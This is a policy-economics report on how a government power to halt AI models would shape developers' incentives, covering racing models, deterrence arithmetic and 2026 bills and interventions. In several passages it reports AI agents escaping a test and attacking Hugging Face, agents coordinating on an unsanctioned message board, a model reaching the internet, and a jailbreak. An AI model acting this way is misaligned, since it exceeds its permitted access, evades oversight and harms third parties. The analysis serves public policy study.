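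The drug companies could easily have raised prices early, and they had a reason to, because a company that had just raised its price by 15% would probably have kept the increase if the government had then limited future ones. Their restraint suggests that the hope of preventing a law can outweigh the incentive to act before it passes. Drug companies could also cooperate more easily than fishing crews. A captain who stayed out of the Phoenix Islands in 2014 would not have stopped the closure, and other boats would have caught the fish. The drug companies had a trade group, public pledges and published prices, which made it easy to see who was keeping to the limit.

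Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Researchers also tend to study places where they suspect a rush, so these examples probably make rushing look more common than it is.

### How closely these cases resemble an emergency power

The fishing ban and the sulfur cap were going to apply on a fixed date whatever anyone did, whereas officials may never use a standby power, so firms have less reason to rush. A fleet that is certain to lose $10 million of future catches to a closure would spend up to that much to catch the fish first. If officials would close the area only in an emergency, and the fleet sees a 5% chance of one, it would spend no more than $500,000. The 130% increase in fishing is therefore a poor guide to how firms would respond to a standby power.

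The woodpecker case is closer to an emergency power because the restriction depended on an event that might not happen. The response was much smaller but not zero, even though most owners would probably never have had a woodpecker on their land. Cutting early cost them little, so even a small risk made it worthwhile. An important difference is that the law did not apply to trees an owner had already cut, while a halt order could cover an AI model that a developer had finished training years earlier.

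The chip controls are an imperfect parallel to a standby power. Buyers did not know when the US would tighten its rules, but once it did, the restriction applied every day, like any ordinary trade rule. It also limited the buyers' supplies regardless of how they behaved.

The drug companies faced a bill that might not pass, so their case is mainly evidence about the period before a standby power exists. But the reasoning of Maxwell and colleagues also applies once the power exists. Officials can then act without a new campaign for a law, so firms have to behave better to keep them from acting. This pressure is weaker if the three keys or a similar procedure makes the power very hard to use.

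Whether avoiding a restriction does any good depends on what triggers it. A bank that wants to stay out of OLA has to stay solvent, which is what Congress intended. The landowners reduced their chance of facing restrictions by destroying the habitat the law was supposed to protect.

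## How an AI halt power would alter a developer's incentives

Congress created OLA partly to end the cheap borrowing that comes from an expected rescue. A halt power would instead impose a new cost, because a developer that received a halt order would lose income from a model it had already paid to build. The threat of that loss would affect the developer's owners and managers directly, whether or not lenders noticed a danger and raised their rates.

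The threat of a halt order is in one way stronger than the threat of resolution, because a halt order could come when a developer is most successful and has the most to lose. The owners of a bank close to resolution have little left to protect, which can tempt them to gamble.

On the other hand, officials would find it easier to do nothing. When a large bank runs out of cash, they have to choose between a sale, a rescue, resolution and bankruptcy, often within a weekend. With a new AI model that shows signs of danger, they can wait another month to decide, and the public may never learn that they had a decision to make.

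Officials would also have less evidence to act on. A large bank publishes accounts, and investors price its shares and debt every day. These measures can mislead, but economists can check them against a long record of bank failures. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) based their starting probability that a technology like AI would prove disastrous on a survey of AI experts. The median expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10%, and the paper doubles that figure to allow for lesser disasters. The estimate is good enough for an illustration, but a company fighting a halt order would find it easy to dispute. A bank can raise more capital to stay clear of OLA, but a developer might not know how to avoid a halt.

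### Whether investors expect a rescue

Lenders could still influence an AI developer that depended on borrowed money. According to BitDegree's *Sam Altman Rejects Idea of Government Bailout for OpenAI*, OpenAI had roughly $1.4 trillion of data center and computing commitments in November 2025, about 70 times its yearly revenue of about $20 billion.

That month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). After an outcry, she said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout, because the US had several leading AI companies and others would replace any that failed (Storyboard18). Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)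 quotes unnamed officials who also ruled out a backstop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers (statement reprinted in Tom's Hardware, 2025).

A crisis can undo promises of this kind, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, did not rely on them. She asked the White House about any plans to support AI companies with public money (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In her letter, she raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. Albergotti disagreed in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025), arguing that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail and that failure is normal in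 Silicon Valley.

Albergotti is right that a software company's failure does not usually set off a run on its competitors, but the companies that finance data centers may be less isolated. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Many of their parent companies also own life insurers, and when a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Losses on AI loans could therefore fall on this public safety net even if Congress never voted to save a developer.

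The dispute continued a year later. In July 2026 the blog naked capitalism reported in *Will the Trump Admin Buy Into OpenAI & Save Softbank?* (2026) that Altman had offered the government a 5% stake in OpenAI. By November Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026) opposed the plan in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* because it would concentrate power in Washington. Campaigners on the left wanted politicians to rule out a rescue in advance. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged them to prepare to resist demands for one, and the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asked Democrats to reject public funds under any circumstances.

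All this shows that people took the possibility of a rescue seriously, but it doesn't show that lenders were counting on one. Testing that would require a price comparison like the one Berndt and colleagues made for banks.

An expected rescue would weaken a halt power. Suppose a data center's lenders would lose 40% of their money if a halt order ruined its main customer. They put the yearly chance of this at 2.5% if the customer is careful and 10% if it hurries, so they charge 100 basis points for the first risk and 400 for the second. If they expect the government to repay them in four cases out of five, they charge only 20 and 80. On $50 billion of debt, hurrying then adds $300 million a year in interest instead of $1.5 billion.

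Government ownership would also weaken the threat of a halt. If a halt order cost a developer $40 billion, a government that owned 5% of it would lose $2 billion by its own decision. That loss would be small compared with a catastrophe, but it would be certain and visible, while the catastrophe might not have happened even without the order.

### When the threat of a halt deters speed

A developer that can build its next model quickly or carefully has to weigh the profit from speed against a higher risk of a halt. Let qf be the chance of an event that would trigger the power if the developer is fast, and qs the chance if it is careful. Let u be the chance that officials then use the power, H the developer's loss if they do, and G its gain from speed. The developer will choose care if

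(qf − qs) × u × H > G

In a purely illustrative case, speed raises the chance of a triggering event from 5% to 20%, the developer expects officials to use the power in half of such events (u = 50%), and a halt would cost it $40 billion. The expected penalty for speed is then 15% × 50% × $40 billion, or $3 billion, so a developer that would gain $1 billion from speed will be careful. If it thinks officials would act only 10% of the time, the expected penalty drops to $0.6 billion and it will hurry. The threat deters this developer as long as it believes u is above about 17%.

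Other changes can weaken the threat just as much:

| Change from the first example | Expected penalty for speed |
|---|---|
| None | $3 billion |
| Officials use the power 10% of the time | $0.6 billion |
| Careful developers trigger the power 18% of the time | $0.4 billion |
| One developer's event halts all five, and the other four are fast | $1.2 billion |
| The developer is worth only $2 billion, so it can lose no more than that | $0.15 billion |

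The case in which careful developers trigger the power 18% of the time shows why measurement is so important. The power deters carelessness to the extent that a developer's own care lowers its chance of being halted, so using it often but almost at random would frighten developers without making them more careful. Halting the whole industry after one company's mistake would also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a careful developer would still be halted for its rivals' haste.

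A halt can also save a developer from its own mistake, which slightly reduces the penalty for speed. Suppose one in twenty triggering events would, without a halt, become a disaster that cost the developer $100 billion. A halt then spares the developer an expected loss of $5 billion, which lowers the halt's net cost to $35 billion and the penalty for speed to about $2.6 billion.

Milder steps may deter more than a drastic halt, because officials would be more willing to order them. A short pause that cost $8 billion and that officials would order 80% of the time would impose an expected penalty for speed of about $1 billion. A $40 billion halt that they would order only 10% of the time would impose an expected penalty of $0.6 billion.

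### How an exemption would cause a rush

Legislators often exempt whatever exists before a law takes effect. If a halt law exempted models finished by its start date, a fast developer with the numbers above could avoid an expected loss of 20% × 50% × $40 billion, or $4 billion, by finishing in time. Doing so would cost it an extra $1 billion in overtime, computing and skipped tests. If the law covered old and new models alike, the developer would not have this reason to hurry.

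A careful developer has only a 5% chance of triggering the power, so an exemption is worth $1 billion to it, no more than rushing would cost. The exemption would therefore appeal most to developers whose models were most likely to need halting. Skipping tests might make those models even more dangerous, and officials would have no power to stop them.

The reward would shrink if developers doubted that the law would pass. With an even chance of passage, the exemption would have an expected value of $2 billion, still enough to justify spending $1 billion. Lueck and Michael describe a similar calculation by landowners who cut their trees before woodpeckers arrived.

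Even if the halt power covered every model, a developer might still release one early so that many customers depended on it by the time officials could stop it. If that lowered the chance of a halt after a triggering event from 50% to 35%, the developer would save an expected $1.2 billion (20% × 15% × $40 billion), slightly more than rushing would cost. Legislators could reduce this incentive by bringing the power into force soon after announcing it, or by requiring developers to plan from the start how they would withdraw a model.

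### Rivals

What a developer gains from speed depends on what its rivals do. Suppose speed is worth $2 billion to it if its main rival is careful, but $5 billion if the rival is fast, because a careful developer would then lose customers. An expected penalty of $3 billion would deter it only if the rival is careful, so each developer will do what it expects the other to do. To make both careful regardless of what they expect, officials would have to use the power more than 83% of the time, which would raise the expected penalty above $5 billion.

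A halt power that covers every serious competitor can work partly by reassuring each of them about the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, the race gets riskier as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they dropped out. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to race.

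*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors with a simpler model. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose there are n teams, ability is spread evenly between 0 and μ, and nobody knows any team's ability, even their own. "Enmity", e, measures how bad a rival's success would be for a team, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

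Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams it is zero. Halving the enmity among five teams reduces the chance from 60% to 20%.

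Knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Newer work suggests that information about rivals can instead make a race safer. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms would like to stop once the danger is high enough, provided that the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past a certain point, but if the news travels too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and learn how strong their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch what their rivals do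 and respond. An agency with a halt power could try to provide only the useful information by confirming that every developer was complying without revealing how good any developer's models were. This might not always help, because Fudenberg and Koh also find that quicker news can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

Theorists disagree about whether fear of disaster restrains a race by itself. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it does not. If a catastrophe would destroy winner and loser alike, waiting protects neither, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. A penalty that falls only on the reckless firm, such as a halt order aimed at one developer, can still restrain it. But in Tan's two-player model the penalty must be at least twice each player's own loss from the catastrophe, and a penalty on a company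 cannot exceed what the company has to lose.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk does restrain both firms. The results differ mainly because Tan assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can keep earning. Their assumption fits the AI industry better so far, though that could change if one developer pulled far ahead.

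In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and whenever the leading firm is ahead of that research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profit responds twice as strongly to its own progress as to its rival's. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 in the model's units, the firms cannot sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing is not a stable outcome.

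A government order that permanently ended both firms' profits would affect their decisions just as a disaster would. If the risk of disaster is only 0.3, the firms race. A further 0.3 risk of such an order would make restraint possible, and a further 0.8 would make racing unstable. Faster safety research could have the same effect without any halt power. If it moved at 90% of the firms' top speed, the risk needed to make restraint possible would fall to 0.1 and the risk needed to make racing unstable would fall to 0.2, so the original 0.3 risk of disaster would exceed both. Real halt orders would probably be temporary, so they would have less effect.

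None of these models includes a halt law that firms can anticipate, so they provide evidence about the pressure to race but not about the rush before such a law takes effect.

Firms would move too fast even without rivals if other people bore most of the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a risky new technology too early for this reason. The remedy is a tax on using the technology before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The tax equals the expected harm that the company would not bear. They assume a 20% chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average, and a 50% chance that a given industry could not stop using the technology afterward. Under these assumptions, if the harm were four times an industry's output and companies bore half of it, the tax would be about 71% of the value the technology produces in that industry.

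Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that a government could credibly threaten to collect the tax only after a disaster, because by then companies would already have stopped using the technology wherever they could. A threat to halt a dangerous model is more credible because officials would still prevent harm by carrying it out.

### Developers too important to halt

A developer whose models run hospitals, banks and government offices may expect officials not to halt them. That expectation would weaken the threat of a halt and give developers a reason to make themselves indispensable, as Warren suspected OpenAI of doing. The banking evidence is discouraging, because Ignatowski and Korte found that the largest banks did not reduce their risks after Congress passed OLA.

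Officials could, however, stop a company from training a new model while letting its older products keep running, which would hurt few customers. If Sacks is right that other companies would take the place of a failed one, halting a single developer should also be bearable. This argument is weaker if the other developers are taking the same risk, since the halted developer's customers would then move to models that are just as dangerous. On balance, the threat of a halt looks believable for a model still in training and much less so for one that millions of people already use.

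### Foreign rivals

Another objection is that a country with a halt power would let countries without one take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view behind this objection, that the US should avoid rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow everyone else's. It argues that racing in this way would not serve a country's own interests, even if one accepts much of what supporters of racing believe.

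Halts themselves would cause little delay on average. If a halt lasts six months, a careful developer with a 2.5% chance of one loses an expected four or five days per model. The threat of a halt would cause a larger delay because it makes developers more careful. Extra testing could add three months to each model the country's developers build, for example, and this delay is greatest when the power works as intended. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large their lead is and how much danger the tests remove.

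A halt power also would not restrain a foreign developer outside its reach. Fudenberg and Koh think their model could apply to competition between the US and China. In that case, a threat that bound only one side would give the other no new reason to slow down. An agreement between the two governments might give both sides a reason to slow down, if each could check that the other was complying.

### Hidden warning signs

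If a bad test result can lead to a halt, a developer has a reason to hide it. Suppose that reporting a dangerous result carries a 50% chance of losing $40 billion, an expected cost of $20 billion. Hiding it carries a 30% chance that officials find out and order the halt anyway, an expected cost of $12 billion, so the developer will hide it. It might also decide not to run the test, so that it has nothing to hide. A halt power could then reduce testing, although its supporters hope for more.

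Treating honest developers more leniently would help. If a developer that reported a problem faced only a pause costing $5 billion, reporting would be cheaper than hiding. Legislators could also require certain tests and let outsiders run them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside companies. They argue this would benefit the developers too, because each would learn sooner if another stopped cooperating. Outsiders can still miss what a company does not show them, so the penalty for hiding a result must be much heavier than the cost of reporting it.

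### Work that stays inside the company

A developer that could not release a model might still use it privately, for example to speed up its own research. If the halt power covered only releases, and the developer kept half of the model's value through private use, a halt would cost it $20 billion instead of $40 billion, and the penalty for speed would fall to $1.5 billion.

Private progress also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains half a year's progress on a rival that kept to the safe pace. The longer AI models stay hidden, the more tempting secret racing becomes, and beyond a certain delay the firms can no longer sustain restraint unless the risk of disaster is very high. Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model creates no danger until its developer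 deploys it. If AI models can do harm while still inside the company, private use is a bigger problem than their results suggest.

The obvious answer is to let officials halt training and internal use as well as release. This would be harder to enforce than a halt on release alone, because the public can see a product on sale but not a model running in a company's own data center. Inspectors would need regular access to the company long before any emergency.

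## How AI developers acted under threatened and actual government intervention in 2026

Members of Congress proposed several powers to halt AI in 2026, but none passed. The executive branch intervened once, in June, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks. After that, every leading developer knew that the federal government could stop a model and might soon get better tools to do it. How developers then behaved is the most direct evidence of how a halt power might affect them, but the evidence is thin because accidents, lawsuits and worried employees were also pushing them toward caution.

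### The powers that Congress considered

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It covers systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

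The Secretary could act only after deciding that one of these incidents had occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

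The company would have to obey while it appealed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes proposed fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, roughly what OpenAI had in late 2025, takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from one model, the company might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The threat would then depend on a separate clause that would let the Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

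Incidents during structured testing do not count, so a developer can look for alarming behavior in the laboratory without fear that finding it will bring a shutdown order. But officials could not act on such a finding and would have to wait for an incident outside testing. The line between the two can be hard to draw. In the month the bill was introduced, OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models that had not agreed to be part of the test.

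The FRONTIER Act, which six members of both parties introduced on the same day, sets a higher bar for harm but lets officials act before an incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

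In October Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials would have to foresee an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found such a risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would then have to prove the danger to a court before it could block the model.

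That is a heavier burden than the Treasury faces in the brief court review under OLA. It would also make developers think a halt less likely. If officials acted on half of all serious warnings and a judge agreed with them 60% of the time, only 30% of serious warnings would end in a halt.

Stronger bills followed in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before any advanced model could go on sale. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

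They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developers' staff or the public could use them. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. These limits would apply in ordinary times, like the caps on bank debt that Chari and Kehoe prefer to emergency powers. One of the bill's sponsors describes its halt power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

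| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | When officials could stop a model | Models that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | After a serious incident outside testing | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In a House committee; Trahan has revised it | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Covered by halt orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating among lawmakers | After proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Officials could block use as well as release |
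| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | In an emergency, or if a model seems unacceptably dangerous before release | Halt orders start almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | By refusing a license | License required before release |

### Whether the bills reward haste

A halt law is most likely to make developers rush to finish models if it exempts those finished before it takes effect. Neither July bill does this. The Kill Switch Act covers systems based on the cost of the computing that went into them, and the FRONTIER Act based on the amount of computing. Both apply regardless of a system's age, so a developer could not escape a halt order by finishing a model early.

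Other duties in the bills do depend on when a model is released. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A model released before the law would need no report until its developer substantially modified it. But writing a report is a small burden compared with losing a model, so this exemption gives developers little reason to release models sooner.

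The SAFE AI Act could give developers a stronger incentive to release models early. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait for most of its measures the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Fishing fleets had slightly less notice, sixteen months, before Kiribati closed its waters. Developers might use the time to release models before government evaluators could test them, unless Congress also applied the tests to models already in use. The halt power would start earlier, which would reduce the danger because officials could still stop the worst of these models.

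Developers also had little reason in 2026 to expect a federal law soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Several senators wanted a halt power, and one draft bill combined it with a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator John Kennedy had a separate kill switch bill, but senators expected neither it nor the competing bills to advance (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to legislate before the November elections "essentially shut". Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

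### The June export controls

The one actual intervention came from the Commerce Department, not from any of these bills. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On June 12, the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from using Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed it.

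The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer that night to be sure of complying (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreigners can obey such an order only by cutting off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

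The government reportedly acted after Amazon told it about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the White House worried that China could use the model. On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison 2026).

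The June order answered one of the main doubts about a halt power, whether any government would stop a leading American company. Officials acted three days after a major launch. They may have found it easier because few customers could have come to depend on the model so soon, and they might be slower to withdraw one that hospitals and banks had used for a year. In banking, Falasconi's estimates suggest that beliefs about rescues first changed when officials let Lehman fail, two years before Congress passed OLA. The June order may likewise have done more than any bill to convince developers that officials would act, though there are no market prices to measure the change.

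But the order did little to show developers how to avoid another one. A developer trying to do so could have strengthened its defenses against jailbreaks, which would have made its models safer. It could also have blocked foreign customers or cultivated friends in the administration, which would have done little or nothing for safety. Lieu criticizes the government for having to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that has no defined risk thresholds and no steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He is promoting his own bill, but he is right that a threat deters carelessness only if developers know what would trigger it.

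The order also did not make OpenAI careful enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face a month later. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a month is a short time to change how a company runs its tests, and the Commerce Department had acted in response to foreign access to a finished product, not loose containment during testing.

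### Government review without a statute

Government review of AI models before release went from voluntary to nearly mandatory in about six months. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review. A Republican and a Democrat who were drafting a broader AI law welcomed the order in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that by December, requiring a license to release a model would in effect have formalized what the administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

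Developers had a good reason to cooperate with a process that Congress had not made compulsory. After June they knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market within hours, and showing officials the model first was an easy way to avoid a sudden removal. A standby power should encourage this kind of cooperation, but the power in this case was an export law that officials could use with little warning. Developers may also have cooperated because they wanted the government as a customer or an ally.

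The companies did not do everything officials asked. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography (Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies' AI models had found weaknesses in methods for keeping data secure. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they announced no pause. The contrast with June suggests that a legal order gets a much faster and fuller response than a request. Two cases are too few to prove this, and the companies may also have believed that continuing the work would help defenders.

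### Pauses, a shelved model and models kept inside

OpenAI held back more visibly than any other developer. On August 18, Axios reported that the company would pause for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

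The pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The changes to its procedures may matter more. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model also has to pass a review before it moves from researchers to other staff, and another before it moves to the public. The halt system resembles the shutdown switch that the Kill Switch Act would require for models in service, but it applies to OpenAI's own training runs.

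The timing suggests that accidents were the main cause of OpenAI's pauses. The first pause came a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the second followed directly from a model reaching the internet. The second pause began four days after Everett and Gold reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the elections. If OpenAI had paused mainly because it feared a new statute, it should have been most cautious when a law looked close. Fear of another order from the executive branch is harder to rule out, because one could have come at any time.

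Lawsuits probably mattered less to the pauses. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, but eight other states sued together on October 14, after the second pause had ended (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They complained mostly about chatbots harming users, not about models escaping control. California sued over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's lawyers could have expected such a case, so the threat of liability may have influenced the pauses before it was filed.

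Employees also put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". Staff see internal test results long before officials do, and losing its best researchers hurts a developer more than many fines would. Employees would exert this pressure without a halt power, though a law that protected or required reports to the government might strengthen it.

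Anthropic's earlier conduct also shows that a developer can restrict access to a model without being ordered to. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. No developer had yet received an order like the one in June, and Lieu and Moran did not introduce their bill until three months later. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, credits the model's announcement with a remarkable shift in the policy debate, after months in which the Trump administration had dismissed security worries about AI. Anthropic's caution preceded the political threat and helped to create it.

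By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many of their employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only (Axios, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

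So the lack of a public release is a bad measure of a developer's restraint. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own research spares the public the risks of release but may increase other risks. The bills differ on internal use. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend it, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before it begins. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that make their technology available to others, so it might not apply to a model used only internally. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act alone, developers might have one more reason to keep their strongest models to themselves.

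### Looking for a rush

There is no public evidence that any developer hurried a training run or a release to get ahead of one of these bills. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on June 9 comes closest to looking rushed, because it came about a week after Trump's executive order, too soon for a 30-day review begun after the order to have finished. But the review was voluntary, so Anthropic did not need to launch early to avoid it, and the company had been giving selected organizations a model of the same class since April.

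This tells us little about what developers would do if a law were certain to pass and exempted older models, because neither condition held in 2026. The European Union provides a case in which both did. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, but Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gave models already on the market until August 2, 2027 to comply. A developer with a model nearly ready in late July could therefore gain two extra years by releasing it a few days sooner. These are some of the main releases from the weeks on either side of the date, according to the developers' own announcements:

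| Release date in 2025 | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Grok 4 | xAI |
| July 11 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI |
| July 28 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai |
| August 1 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google |
| **August 2** | **EU duties begin** | |
| August 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| August 5 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| August 7 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| August 21 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek |

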